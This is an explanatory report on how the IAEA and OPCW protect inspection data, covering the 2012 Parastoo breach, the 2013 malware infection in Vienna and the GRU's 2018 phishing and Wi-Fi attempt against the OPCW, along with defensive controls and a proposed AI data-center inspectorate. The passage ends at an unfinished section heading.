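# Cyber intrusions into verification organizations and the leakage of inspection data

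## What inspectorates collect and how they promise to protect it

An inspectorate checks whether the parties to an agreement keep it. Two of the best known deal with weapons of mass destruction. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), in Vienna, checks that states do not divert nuclear material from reactors and fuel factories into bombs. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, checks that the parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention destroy their chemical weapons and make no new ones. Inspectors from both enter sites normally closed to outsiders and leave with measurements, photographs and samples. Spies want that material. Hackers got into an IAEA server in 2012, and Russian officers tried to reach the OPCW's network in 2018.

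Inspection data means everything an inspectorate receives or records about a facility, including official declarations, drawings, sensor readings, samples, notes and findings. The inspected party is the state or company whose facility the inspectors check.

### What the inspectorates receive

Most of what the IAEA knows about a country's nuclear program comes from that country's own government, according to the agency's 2024 brochure on safeguards (its term for its checks). The reporting terms come from the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), better known as INFCIRC/153, the template for the agreement that each state without nuclear weapons must conclude with the agency under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A state first sends design information on each facility: its purpose, capacity, location and layout, and the route that nuclear material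 takes through it. It also sends an inventory of all its nuclear material, followed by regular accounting reports that identify each batch, the date it moved, and its origin and destination.

Inspectors add their own measurements, samples, and the output of cameras and radiation detectors that stay in the facility. They also seal containers so that they can tell at the next visit whether one has been opened. States that accept a further agreement, the Additional Protocol, also provide information on uranium mines, every building on a nuclear site, research that involves no nuclear material, and the manufacture and export of sensitive equipment. By June 2025 it was in force in 138 states that also had a full safeguards agreement, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025).

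The IAEA collects a large amount of inspection data for an organization with fewer than 900 safeguards staff. In 2025 the agency carried out nearly 3,000 verifications in the field, collected nearly 1,000 samples, maintained nearly 1,400 cameras, checked more than 24,000 seals and acquired more than 2,800 commercial satellite images. Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) reports these figures from a video shown at the agency's November 2026 symposium. Until about 2017 inspections also produced hundreds of thousands of paper documents a year. IAEA's *IT Upgrades Strengthen Nuclear Safeguards Worldwide* describes the plan to replace them with searchable electronic records, which help analysts find information faster but would presumably help an intruder do the same.

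The OPCW also starts from declarations. A state declares any chemical weapons and weapons factories it has, and every year it declares the industrial plants whose chemicals fall under the convention. Inspectors then visit some of these plants. In November 2026 they went to three in Shanghai and Jiangsu, including an engineering-plastics plant of Mitsubishi Gas Chemical. China's industry ministry (MIIT) counted these as the 23rd to 25th inspections of the country's civilian industry that year, and the 565th to 567th since China joined the convention (*上海江苏三企业通过禁止化学武器组织现场视察*, 2026).

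Inspectorates sometimes receive a whole archive at once. Jeles (2026), in *Syria submits 100,000 documents on deposed regime’s chemical program*, reported for the Syrian state news agency that the new government had given the OPCW around 100,000 documents. The OPCW (2017), in its Policy on Confidentiality, also counts dust, used filters and even an inspector's clothes as possible carriers of information, since a chemist can learn from the residue what a plant makes.

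### The custody chain

Custody means physical possession of the data, or of the device that stores it, at a given moment. The data changes hands several times. For example, when a fuel factory ships a batch of low-enriched uranium to a power plant, the record of that batch moves roughly as follows under the IAEA's rules.

1. The factory's operator measures the batch and enters it in the accounting records. The operator has custody, and the records must stay available for at least five years.
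2. The national nuclear authority turns the entry into a report and sends it to Vienna within 30 days of the end of the month. The authority and the IAEA now each hold a copy. States can deliver such reports through an encrypted web portal.
3. An inspector visits the factory, compares the books with the report and measures some of the material. The inspector has custody of the resulting notes and readings until they reach headquarters. Cameras and detectors remain in the factory, where the IAEA owns the device but the operator controls the building around it. Some send their data straight to Vienna; the agency monitored 165 facilities remotely in 2023.
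4. Any sample goes to the IAEA's laboratories at Seibersdorf, near Vienna. They can pass samples on to a network of 25 further laboratories, which belong to member states and the European Commission. While one of those laboratories works on a sample, an outside institution has custody.
5. Headquarters in Vienna receives the state's report, the inspector's results, the laboratory's results and the camera data. The IAEA's safeguards department has custody.
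6. A state evaluation group, which is a team of analysts responsible for one country, reads all this alongside satellite images, publications and tips from other governments. Custody stays with the IAEA, but the analysts need the data together and in readable form.
7. The Director General reports the conclusions to the Board of Governors, the committee of member states that oversees the agency. Each government on the Board now has custody of its own copy.

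Individual batches rarely appear at the last stage. Governments normally receive a conclusion, for example that a country's declared material stayed in peaceful use, but they receive more detail in disputed cases. IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026) went to the Board and, in parallel, to the United Nations Security Council, marked "For official use only". The most detailed data is therefore held in Vienna, at stages five and six. The number of organizations with a copy rises sharply at stage seven.

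The cameras and seals at stage three maintain what inspectors call continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record showing that nobody moved or altered anything between inspections. If the record has a gap, inspectors may have to measure the material again.

Chemical inspections follow a similar path, with some differences in who holds what. Laboratories approved by the OPCW, known as designated laboratories, analyze samples that leave the site. In July 2025, the OPCW (2025) told member states that a team had visited nine places in Syria, five of them only suspected of a link to chemical weapons. The team had taken samples from one of the five, and designated laboratories were analyzing them.

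The bigger difference is that the OPCW sends member states the declarations as well as its conclusions. It sends some of these documents through an electronic exchange system, SIX. In a May 2025 note, the OPCW (2025) listed twice-yearly redacted declarations and the annual verification report among the documents that registered states may receive through the system. Use is optional, and a state can still hand over its papers in person. The OPCW (2026) planned to send out the verification report for 2025 through SIX too.

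### The legal promises

Paragraph 5 of INFCIRC/153 contains the oldest of these promises, which is still the basic one for nuclear inspections. Under it, the IAEA must take "every precaution" to keep companies' secrets safe, along with anything else confidential that it learns in its work. The agency may not publish what it obtains or pass it to any state, organization or person, with narrow exceptions. It may give specific information to the Board and to staff who need it for their duties, but only as far as the agency's task requires. The Board can also decide to publish summaries if the states concerned agree. The same document gives states the right to have the agency study especially sensitive designs on their own premises.

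Article 15 of the Additional Protocol, which the Board approved in 1997, goes further. It requires the IAEA to maintain a "stringent regime" against the disclosure of commercial, technological and industrial secrets. The regime must include principles for handling confidential information, conditions of employment for staff, and procedures for breaches. The Board approves and periodically reviews it. Neither clause prescribes a particular technical safeguard, so a state that signs is trusting the agency to choose good ones and keep them current.

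The Chemical Weapons Convention has much more extensive written rules. Under its *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*, usually called the Confidentiality Annex, the OPCW may request only the minimum data it needs, and inspectors may not record incidental information unrelated to compliance. Staff get access only on a need-to-know basis. The secretariat must store information in a form that does not directly identify the facility, as far as effective verification allows. A state must be notified at least 30 days before an employee is cleared to see confidential information about it. Employees have a duty not to disclose secrets, which continues after they leave, and they sign secrecy agreements that run for five years after their departure.

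The OPCW also sorts confidential information into three levels, according to the harm that a disclosure could do.

| Level | Harm from disclosure | Typical contents |
|---|---|---|
| OPCW Restricted | Prejudice to the convention, a state or a company | General reports on verification, routine confidential letters |
| OPCW Protected | Substantial damage | Unpublished production technology, inspection plans, inspection reports |
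| OPCW Highly Protected | Serious damage | Samples and their analysis, site plans and photographs, process diagrams, customer lists |

The state that submits a declaration chooses which of the three classification levels applies to it. The state also chooses how to deliver it, according to a supplement to the OPCW's declarations handbook (OPCW, 2008). If a state forgets to mark a document that looks confidential, the Director-General gives it a provisional level. Inspectors who come across unmarked sensitive information on site must treat it as Highly Protected until the state tells them otherwise. Classification lasts indefinitely unless the state sets a term, and the OPCW cannot declassify a state's information without the state's written consent.

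An OPCW document's classification level determines how carefully recipients must handle it, but not who they are. Even at the highest classification, member states have a right to one another's initial and annual declarations, so that each can satisfy itself that the others comply. Each state must protect what it receives at the level set for it and explain its handling arrangements if asked. A chemical company's secrets therefore depend on the practices of many foreign ministries as well as on the OPCW. For nuclear data, by contrast, paragraph 5 of INFCIRC/153 denies other governments access unless an exception applies.

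The remedies for a confidentiality breach are more limited than the duties to prevent one. An investigation must follow if the Director-General sees sufficient signs of a breach or a state alleges one. Staff members responsible face discipline, and in serious cases the Director-General can waive their legal immunity. A special commission hears disputes between a state and the organization. But the OPCW accepts no liability for breaches by its staff, so a company whose process diagram reaches a competitor cannot count on the inspectorate for compensation.

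Inspected parties insist on such clauses partly for financial reasons. A process diagram or a customer list is valuable to a rival, and the inspected company gets nothing in return for showing it. When a company asks the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) for special treatment of a document, the NRC has to weigh the company's competitive position against the American commitment to cooperate with the IAEA. Under INFCIRC/153, a state can also ask for a separate accounting zone around a commercially sensitive production step, so that inspectors can count what goes in and what comes out.

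Security is another reason to protect inspection data. The IAEA's *Security of Nuclear Information*, a guide for governments, warns that people who plan a malicious act involving nuclear material may benefit from sensitive information. For example, a plan of a nuclear plant can help a saboteur. States also have military secrets near what they have agreed to show, and a state that expects leaks will show less. The OPCW justifies its whole confidentiality policy on the grounds that states accept intrusive inspections only if they believe that the inspectors will protect what they find. States can also abuse confidentiality, so the OPCW's rules forbid them to use secrecy labels to hide a violation.

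### The proposal to inspect AI data centers

Some researchers want a comparable inspectorate for artificial intelligence. Training a leading AI model takes thousands of specialized chips, which are expensive and sit in large data centers, so governments could agree to limit training and send inspectors to the data centers to check. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) drafts such a treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 arithmetic operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. Inspectors would at first have continuing physical access to the chips.

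No AI inspectorate exists as of December 2026. Scher and colleagues conceded that the political will for their agreement was missing, and they listed leaks of sensitive information through verification among its drawbacks. Judging from proposals like theirs and the practice of the IAEA and the OPCW, an AI inspectorate might hold chip inventories and records of training runs. The comparison with those agencies is limited because a rival could learn little about building a reactor from a uranium inventory, whereas some of the data that could prove what a chip was computing might also reveal how a company builds its models.

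### Basic terms of information security

Security specialists distinguish three properties of data that an attacker can damage. Confidentiality means that only authorized people can read the data, so a rival who copies a customer list violates it. Integrity means that nobody has changed the data without authority, for example by editing 20 kilograms to 19 in an accounting report. Availability means that authorized people can use the data when they need it, which they cannot do if the server is down on the day of an inspection. The legal promises above mostly concern confidentiality, but the inspectorate's findings depend at least as much on integrity, because a camera recording that somebody could have altered is not reliable evidence.

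Encryption protects confidentiality by scrambling data so that only someone with the right key can read it. A key is a secret, in practice a long number. In a toy cipher that moves each letter three places down the alphabet, "seal" becomes "vhdo", and the key is 3. An eavesdropper could try all 25 possible shifts in a minute. A modern cipher with a 256-bit key has 2^256 possible keys, far too many to try. Some systems use two keys, a public key that scrambles data and a private key that unscrambles it. A factory could encrypt a report with the IAEA's public key, which anyone may have, and only the holder of the private key in Vienna could open it. Encryption does not help once the data is open on an analyst's screen. A thief with the analyst's credentials (the username, password or token used to log in) may see whatever the analyst sees.

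A hash is a short fingerprint of a file, calculated with a fixed public algorithm. With the common algorithm SHA-256, the hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, while capitalizing the first letter changes the whole result, which then begins 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to construct two different files with the same SHA-256 hash, so an operator can use one as a commitment. For example, a plant operator gives the inspectorate the hash of a logbook in January and keeps the logbook. In June the operator shows the logbook and the inspector recalculates the hash. A match shows that the contents are the same as in January, but not that they were true then. If the contents are easy to guess, the hash can reveal them. When a file holds only a number between 1 and 1,000, for instance, anyone with the hash can try all thousand. The usual remedy is to add a long random string to the file before hashing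 it.

Digital signatures show who issued a file and that nobody has changed it since. They also use a pair of keys, but here the private key signs and the public key checks. In an example with very small numbers, the signer keeps 7 secret and publishes 3 and 33. To sign the message 4, the signer raises 4 to the seventh power, which gives 16,384, divides by 33 and sends the remainder, 16. Anyone can then cube 16 to get 4,096, divide by 33 and find the remainder 4, which matches the message. If somebody changes the message to 5 in transit, the check fails. A forger could work out the 7 almost at once from numbers this small, so real keys of this type run to hundreds of digits. In practice, the signer signs the hash of a file instead of the file itself. A surveillance camera can sign its pictures this way before they leave the plant. The check in Vienna is only as reliable as the protection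 of the camera's private key, because a thief who extracts that key can sign false pictures that pass.

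## The 2012 IAEA server breach and the 2013 malware infection

On November 25, 2012, a previously unknown group published the email addresses of experts who worked with the IAEA. The group called itself Parastoo, Farsi for the swallow, and posted the list on Cryptome, a website that publishes leaked documents. The Associated Press' *UN nuclear agency reports being hacked* (2012) put the number of experts at more than 100. Free Beacon's *Hacking the IAEA* put it at nearly 200, including an employee of the US Department of Energy.

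Parastoo wanted the experts to sign a petition for an IAEA investigation of Dimona, the site where many outsiders assume Israel makes nuclear weapons. The group warned that if an accident happened at Dimona, people might consider the experts "a partner in crime", and Parastoo would publish their whereabouts and personal details. It also promised to keep the IAEA's information safe unless there was another "motorbike & magnet bomb cocktail". DW's *Hackers steal atomic contacts* (2012) quoted that phrase alongside Iran's accusation that Israel and the United States had killed one of its top scientists.

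The IAEA admitted the theft on November 27. Its spokeswoman, Gill Tudor, said the information came from "an old server that was shut down some time ago". According to SpaceDaily, she added that the agency had already acted on a possible vulnerability in that server. On November 29 the Director General, Yukiya Amano, told reporters that the hack had happened several months earlier. AFP's *IAEA head 'confident' no sensitive information hacked* (2012) reported that Amano was confident nobody had stolen safeguards information, but that he also said "We don't know everything".

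Parastoo published a second batch within hours. The group said it contained confidential documents, satellite images, official letters and presentations taken from one of the IAEA's new servers, according to a Reuters report in The Forward, *Hackers Claim To Have ‘Confidential’ IAEA Information*. Free Beacon's *IAEA Incursion* reported that the post also contained more staff addresses and a list of at least 15 parts of the IAEA's systems that the group claimed to control. The IAEA declined to comment.

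### What the IAEA confirmed and what it left open

In November 2012 the IAEA confirmed only that somebody had taken contact details from an old server. Parastoo claimed to have a "total backup" of that server, access to newer ones, and confidential documents about safeguards.

Specialists doubted the last claim. Mark Hibbs of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, looked at the satellite images and saw no obvious sign that they contained confidential IAEA data. Jeffrey Lewis, a nonproliferation researcher, looked up the people on the first list and concluded in Arms Control Wonk's *IAEA Hacking* (2012) that they worked with the Atomic and Molecular Data Unit, which compiles physical measurements for fusion research and has no part in inspections. Recorded Future's *Anti-Israel Hackers Parastoo Prepare for OpIsrael Anniversary* (2014) nevertheless counts the second batch as verified, based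 on a Reuters report of November 30. That seems to be a mistake, since Reuters wrote that day that it could not immediately verify the material.

*Report of the IAEA Nuclear Data Section* (Capote Noy and Forrest, 2014), a technical report for nuclear physicists, gave a fuller account 17 months later. It covered the website of the section, which publishes databases on nuclear reactions. The section took the site down on April 29, 2012 because of security problems and reopened it on May 11. The immediate problems were gone, but "deep seated" ones remained, and attackers exploited them later that year in a well-publicized attack on "several IAEA sites". The IAEA's leadership then ordered fundamental changes. The site was offline from November 30, the day after Parastoo's second post, until January 28, 2013. *Nuclear Data Activities in the IAEA-NDS* (Forrest, 2013), a set of slides, also listed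 a one-week shutdown in February 2012, so the site had problems for most of the year.

This account covers more than the public statement, which was about one old server. The two are compatible if the server was still in use when the attackers got in and the agency retired it before they published. The section did change hardware in 2012, moving its own website and that of the Atomic and Molecular Data Unit onto separate machines. But the public was using the flawed website until the end of November, so Parastoo's claim about newer servers was probably at least partly true. The claim about confidential safeguards documents still has no support.

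Lewis theorized instead that the group "somehow acquired an old IAEA server" that nobody had wiped. The 2014 account points to an online attack, though it does not rule out a discarded machine as a further source. Capote Noy and Forrest gave few details to avoid helping other attackers, so the IAEA has never publicly explained which flaw let the attackers in or how far they got.

The IAEA did not name a culprit. At an event in Washington in December 2012, Amano said that an Iranian-looking name did not prove an Iranian origin, according to a news report reposted by the blog techbyyte (2012). Parastoo's own statements are weak evidence, given its later record. Recorded Future judged that the group's releases of data from the US Department of Energy and the publisher IHS Jane's in early 2013 appeared genuine, although Chinese hackers may have carried out the Department of Energy theft. After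 that, the group mostly took credit for events already in the news. For example, eight months after an attack on a Californian electricity substation, it claimed to have taken part.

### Why retired machines leak

An old server that stays connected to a network becomes easier to break into over time. The administrator who set it up changes jobs, the security updates stop, and nobody reads the logs, while attackers learn of new flaws in its software. A list of names on its disk remains useful to them for years.

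Unplugging the server solves that problem but leaves the data on the disk. Deleting a file normally removes only the entry the computer uses to find it. The contents remain until other data overwrites them, and recovery software can often bring them back. Anyone who buys the machine second-hand, or takes it from a storeroom, may be able to read the deleted files. Backup drives create the same risk, and people forget them more easily because they sit in drawers.

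The Nuclear Data Section had only about 17 posts, but its list of main hardware for 2012 and 2013 includes six servers, five Linux computers for calculations, 16 desktops, nine laptops, two tablets and 12 external backup drives. Capote Noy and Forrest also mention two Linux computers and an older server that the section had taken out of service, but they do not explain what happened to the disks.

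### What a list of experts is worth

The addresses in the first post revealed nothing about any inspection, and many were probably already on university websites. But the list connected their owners to the IAEA. An attacker trying to reach the agency's data needs to know whom its staff trust, and a list of outside collaborators provides those names.

The most likely use of the address list is phishing, in which a fraudulent message tricks the recipient into opening a harmful file or entering a password on a fake website. A message to a fusion physicist about the agenda of the next IAEA meeting on beryllium walls, apparently from the official who runs it, is much harder to spot than a general message to thousands of people. The section's newsletter prints the titles, dates and organizers of such meetings, so a forger with the address list would have had most of the necessary material. An attacker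 who takes over the physicist's account can then write to IAEA staff from a genuine address.

The agency recognized this kind of risk. *The Challenges of Cybersecurity in the Nuclear Industry*, published in the IAEA Bulletin in 2013, discussed Red October, a virus that had collected sensitive information in more than 60 countries for up to five years before its discovery in October 2012. It also warned that attackers could reuse information from infected networks in later attacks.

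Parastoo itself used the list for intimidation. Even a threat that wasn't credible could frighten a scientist who had agreed to help with a database and was now reading about bombs and accomplices. Lewis pointed out that the group had chosen its targets badly, since these people had no influence over what the IAEA does in Israel. Inspectorates depend on outside specialists, and some may decline future invitations if helping exposes them.

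A foreign intelligence service could also quietly use such a list to find people to recruit, by checking who travels to Vienna, who has money problems and who has moved closer to confidential work. There is no public evidence that anyone did this with the Parastoo list. A list of inspectors would be far more useful for recruitment, and it could also help an inspected party watch the inspectors.

### The 2013 malware infection

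Less than a year later, on October 21, 2013, the IAEA told member states in a confidential note that malware had infected some of its computers in recent months. Reuters (2013) saw the note the next day. The computers were in common areas of the Vienna International Centre, the agency's headquarters, where IAEA staff and officials from member states work and meet. The agency believed that the infection had compromised data from some visitors' USB drives, including during the September meetings of the Board of Governors and the General Conference, the annual assembly of all member states. It did not believe that the drives themselves were infected, and it said that no data from its own network had leaked.

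The IAEA did not publish the technical details. Malware of this kind would typically wait until someone plugged in a drive, copy the files in the background, and store them or send them to the attacker over the internet. The user would open or print a document as usual, and the drive would show no trace of the theft.

The security researcher Graham Cluley found the pattern odd because malware normally spreads through USB drives and also steals from the computer it has infected, he told Infosecurity Magazine (*UN Nuclear Agency Computers Infected with Malware*). Software that only reads the drives attracts less attention, because it leaves nothing on a delegate's drive for a foreign ministry's virus scanner to find. Cluley thought the computers might have been shared machines attached to a printer or scanner, or a "sheepdip" computer, which an organization sets aside to check visitors' drives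 for viruses. In either case, many people would have plugged their drives into the same few machines. Cluley took this as a hint of a targeted operation, but stressed that little information was public. The magazine suspected an Iranian group but offered little evidence beyond the Parastoo affair.

The timing made the infection more serious than one would guess from the number of computers. Delegates to the September meetings gather in one building, and their governments hold the IAEA's confidential country reports. A delegate's drive may hold a draft speech, voting instructions from the capital, or a copy of a safeguards report. The safeguards report is inspection data, although by then a government holds it. Encrypting the drive would have helped little, because the malware can read whatever the delegate unlocks to open or print.

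### How far outsiders can check the assurances

After both incidents, the IAEA assured its member states that the intruders had not reached its sensitive data. Outsiders could test only a small part of this claim. Lewis could identify the experts' unit from the published addresses alone, and Hibbs could judge the satellite images by looking at them, but neither could know what Parastoo had copied but not published. Recorded Future's review, which runs to February 2014, lists only two releases of IAEA data. This is some evidence that Parastoo had nothing more damaging to release, but it is little evidence about other intruders, because a spy who found the same flaws would not have announced it.

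The layout of the IAEA's systems is a better reason to believe the assurance about 2012. Capote Noy and Forrest said the section's in-house servers sat in a separate zone between the internet and the agency's internal network, and that staff connected to them through protected tunnels in the firewall. If the arrangement was similar before the attack, an intruder on the public website would still have had to get through the firewall to reach safeguards files. The agency's logs might show whether anybody did, but outsiders could not see them, and Amano expressed confidence while the agency was still analyzing the attack.

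The IAEA's later publications would not have helped a member state to check. In May 2013 the section head told readers of the IAEA's *Nuclear Data Newsletter* (2013) that a "major redesign of the servers" had disrupted services, and promised a fuller description in the next issue. That issue described the restored services and the move to rented servers, but the section head's letter did not mention an attack. The agency's summary of the year gave "increased security and cost savings" as the benefits of the move.

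The 2013 assurance that no data left "the IAEA network" may be true, but its wording is also too narrow, because it does not cover confidential documents on the delegates' drives. Each government could estimate its own loss only if its delegates remembered which computers they had used and what their drives contained.

### Controls that would have helped

The cheapest remedy for forgotten machines is an inventory of every server, laptop and backup drive, which should list the person responsible for each, the data it holds and the date it is due to retire. The inspectorate can then scan its network regularly and compare the results with the inventory. If a scan finds a machine that is not listed, no one is looking after it, and someone should either take responsibility for it or switch it off. The same exercise can reveal data in the wrong place, such as a list of collaborators on a server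 meant for publishing physics tables.

When an organization retires a computer, a technician should erase the whole disk, and a second person should try to recover data from it before it leaves the building, because erasure can fail without warning. Solid-state drives, for instance, keep spare areas that ordinary overwriting may miss, so they need the manufacturer's erase command or physical destruction. Deleting old files on a schedule also reduces the data left on any disk that technicians overlook.

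If the 2014 account is right, however, wiping would not have protected the website. The section reopened it in May 2012, after less than two weeks, with the deeper flaws still in place. During the closure that began on November 30, the site's third that year, the section rewrote many of the applications and moved the site to rented servers outside the headquarters. It also introduced security scans of all its web content. Restoring the missing functions took most of 2013, which suggests that the spring repair had left much of the work undone.

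The simplest control against an infection like the one in 2013 is to stop offering shared terminals for delegates' files. Delegates can bring their own laptops and receive meeting documents through an encrypted portal. Some will still need a public computer, so the agency can disable the USB ports on those machines and restore their software from a clean copy after each user. Printing is harder because the agency's printer is also a shared machine, but a small printer in each delegation's office would avoid that problem. If the inspectorate keeps a station for checking visitors' drives, that station should have no network connection, and technicians should rebuild it from a clean copy before every large meeting.

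## Russian operations against the OPCW and the anti-doping agencies

The IAEA named no culprit for either of the Vienna incidents. The attempt on the OPCW in April 2018 is much better documented, because Dutch officers stopped four Russians outside the building and kept the equipment the men left behind. Most of the details come from the US Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Aleksei Sergeyevich Morenets* (2018), an indictment of seven officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. The Dutch military intelligence service, MIVD, presented its own evidence on October 4, 2018, in the 35 slides of the Dutch Ministry of Defence's *GRU close access cyber operation against OPCW* (2018). The American charges are accusations, as the US Department of Justice's *U.S. Charges Russian GRU Officers with International Hacking* notes, and the defendants are presumed innocent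 until convicted.

The Hague attempt was a close-access operation, which means hacking from near the target, for example through its Wi-Fi, instead of over the internet.

### The poisoning investigations and the first emails

On March 4, 2018, Sergei Skripal, a former GRU officer and double agent, and his daughter fell gravely ill in Salisbury, England. British scientists identified the poison as Novichok, a military nerve agent, and the OPCW set out to check their result independently. The OPCW was also due to analyze an April 7 chemical attack on Douma in Syria, where Russian forces were supporting the government. The UK government's *Minister for Europe statement* said that serving GRU officers had carried out the Salisbury poisoning. The agency that sent hackers to The Hague was therefore also a suspect in one of the OPCW's cases.

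In a second indictment, from 2020, the US Department of Justice accused six other GRU officers of a series of attacks that included phishing the Salisbury investigators before the Wi-Fi attempt. On April 5, one of the officers created an email account that imitated a German weekly newspaper and wrote to about 60 addresses at the British defense laboratory that had identified the Novichok. On April 6, somebody posing as a British journalist sent about 20 emails to OPCW addresses, offering information about the poisoning. The OPCW replied that the information should go to the British authorities and supplied three email addresses, which the hackers then targeted with phishing emails. A second fake journalist also sent the OPCW about 19 emails on April 6.

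The prosecutors did not report whether these emails deceived anyone at the OPCW. But the organization's reply gave the hackers three new targets and a plausible reason to contact them, since the hackers could truthfully say that the OPCW had referred them.

### Four days in The Hague

The four men flew to the Netherlands on April 10 on diplomatic passports with almost identical serial numbers, according to DutchNews.nl (2018). An official from the Russian embassy escorted them through customs. Aleksei Morenets and Evgenii Serebriakov were the hackers, and Oleg Sotnikov and Alexey Minin supported them. Morenets still had the receipt for that day's taxi ride to a Moscow airport from a street behind the headquarters of Unit 26165, the GRU unit both hackers belonged to.

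The team checked into a hotel next to the OPCW. On April 11, Sotnikov and Minin rented a car, which carried the team's equipment in its trunk. On April 12, all four checked into a second hotel, also next to the OPCW. Lizzie Dearden wrote in The Independent that they chose The Hague Marriott for its view of the headquarters.

On Friday, April 13, they parked the car beside the OPCW's property with the trunk facing the building. The antenna lay under a jacket, pointed at the headquarters. An operator could control the equipment from an attached laptop or remotely over 4G. The team switched it on, and MIVD intervened at about 4:30 p.m. The men tried to destroy their phones, DutchNews.nl reported, and they were carrying 20,000 euros and 20,000 dollars in cash. The Dutch escorted them out of the country the same day, according to the defense minister's letter to parliament, *Disruption of a GRU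 cyber operation in The Hague* (Dutch Ministry of Defence, 2018).

The men also had train tickets from The Hague to Bern for April 17. On April 9, the day before the team flew out, one of them had searched online for the Spiez Laboratory, near Bern in Switzerland. The laboratory, one of those designated by the OPCW, was working on the Salisbury poison. The US Department of Justice concluded that it was the team's next target. This would make sense, because an attacker who cannot get a result from the inspectorate may be able to steal it from the laboratory that produced it.

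The Dutch neither arrested the men nor watched them for longer to see what they were after. *The GRU close access operation against the OPCW in perspective* (2018), a post on the intelligence blog Electrospaces, suggests some reasons. Governments usually send foreign spies home, partly because a trial would draw attention to intelligence work and partly because they want the same treatment for their own officers. The MIVD may also have wanted to keep any intruder out of an international organization's network. The early intervention protected the OPCW, but it prevented investigators from seeing which computers or files the team would have targeted.

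The team removed their garbage from the hotel room but kept a taxi receipt and a laptop that listed the Wi-Fi networks from earlier missions. According to the blog post, this carelessness suggests that the GRU did not consider such trips very risky, at least in the Netherlands. The post also cites a report in the Dutch newspaper NRC that a Russian at the embassy may have given the operation away by constantly phoning Moscow.

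### How the two-step method works

According to the US Department of Justice, the GRU usually tried hacking its targets remotely from Russia first and sent a team abroad only if that did not produce enough.

The remote attacks typically used phishing. In December 2014, for example, members of Unit 26165 registered a web address resembling that of Westinghouse, an American nuclear company that supplies reactor fuel to Ukraine. At least five employees received what looked like routine messages from the company's mail server, with a link to a fake login page. Once the hackers had confirmed that a stolen password worked, they redirected the employee to the real Westinghouse network so that nothing seemed wrong.

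If phishing failed to get a password, or got one only from someone without access to the files the GRU wanted, the GRU could send officers to wherever the people with access were. The officers broke into the Wi-Fi at the target's office or hotel, while colleagues in Russia researched technical questions for them, such as the weaknesses of a hotel's routers. Once the team had captured someone's credentials or got into a laptop, it passed the access to those colleagues, who could spend weeks searching the victim's files after the officers had left.

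Wi-Fi attracts attackers because its radio signals reach outside the building. An organization's firewall filters traffic from the internet, but a computer that joins the office Wi-Fi may already be behind it. Hotel guests have even less protection, because the hotel runs the network and they cannot check who else is using it.

The team in The Hague had two sets of equipment. The system in the trunk could intercept Wi-Fi signals over a long distance and collect users' credentials. Serebriakov's backpack contained signal boosters and a Wi-Fi Pineapple, a device that costs about $100 and imitates a legitimate network so that victims connect to it by mistake. The victim's internet traffic then passes through the device, and its operator can read unprotected traffic or redirect the victim to a harmful page.

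Encrypting a Wi-Fi network may not protect it from this kind of attack. *The GRU close access operation against the OPCW in perspective* compares the Russian system with one that the US National Security Agency used in Afghanistan. Leaked documents show that the American system redirected a target's web traffic to a server that infected the computer, and it seems to have worked even on encrypted networks. MIVD's director, Onno Eichelsheim, told reporters that the Russian technique had been new to the service but did not explain how it worked, so it is unclear how the team planned to get past the OPCW's defenses or how likely it was to succeed.

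The emails of April 6 and the team's arrival four days later fit the two-step pattern. But the emails apparently came from a different unit, 74455, and the public evidence does not show that the team traveled because the emails had failed. The two units may have been working on the same target separately.

After the trip failed, the GRU went back to email. In May 2018 it sent OPCW employees phishing messages that impersonated the Swiss federal authorities, according to the UK government's *UK exposes Russian cyber attacks*. British analysts thought the recipients were probably about to attend a conference in Spiez. The OPCW and its Swiss laboratory were apparently still targets a month after the Dutch sent the team home.

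### Russia's denial and the unknown motive

In a brief statement when the operation became public, the OPCW (2018) said that it had observed more "cyber-related activities" since early 2018, had taken measures against them and had informed its member states. It also thanked the Netherlands, which as host country is responsible for protecting the headquarters. It did not describe the activities or say whether any had succeeded. "Early 2018" could mean January, in which case the increase began before the Salisbury poisoning, but it could equally mean March.

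Russia denied everything. Deputy Foreign Minister Sergey Ryabkov called the American accusations "groundless", according to *Russia Charged With OPCW Hacking Attempt* (Sanders-Zakre, 2018) in Arms Control Today. The Foreign Ministry also spoke of "western spy mania", according to Defence Online. It said the four were technical experts who had come to test the cybersecurity of Russian diplomatic missions. The evidence for a hacking attempt is strong despite this explanation. Such a test might well require Wi-Fi equipment, but not a hidden antenna pointed at the OPCW. The explanation also doesn't account for the equipment having connected to a Swiss hotel's Wi-Fi in 2016, on the dates when somebody hacked a Canadian official there.

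The evidence about the operation's purpose is much weaker. According to Computer Weekly, Eichelsheim said that the technical evidence made it "impossible to be sure" why the team had targeted the OPCW, though the timing coincided with the Salisbury and Douma investigations. The team may have wanted the laboratory results before the OPCW announced them, so that Russia could prepare its reply. It may have wanted to know where samples came from, who had given evidence, or what other governments had told the OPCW. Defence Online published another theory, from Ross Rustici of the security company Cybereason, that information about Syria left out of the official reports would be valuable to the Russian military there. The traveling team may not have known the purpose, since officers who only have to get into a network don't need to know what their colleagues will look for. There is no public evidence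 on whether the office Wi-Fi gave access to any inspection data.

The Dutch government made the operation public partly because it expected exposing the officers to hamper future missions. That may be true of those four men, whose names and faces are now well known, but it did not stop the GRU. The UK government's *Profile GRU cyber and hybrid threat operations* attributes to Unit 26165 a 2022 campaign against German and Czech political institutions that exploited unknown flaws in Microsoft Outlook. It also lists the hacking of internet cameras between 2022 and 2024 to map foreign aid to Ukraine.

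### Passwords from Rio and Lausanne

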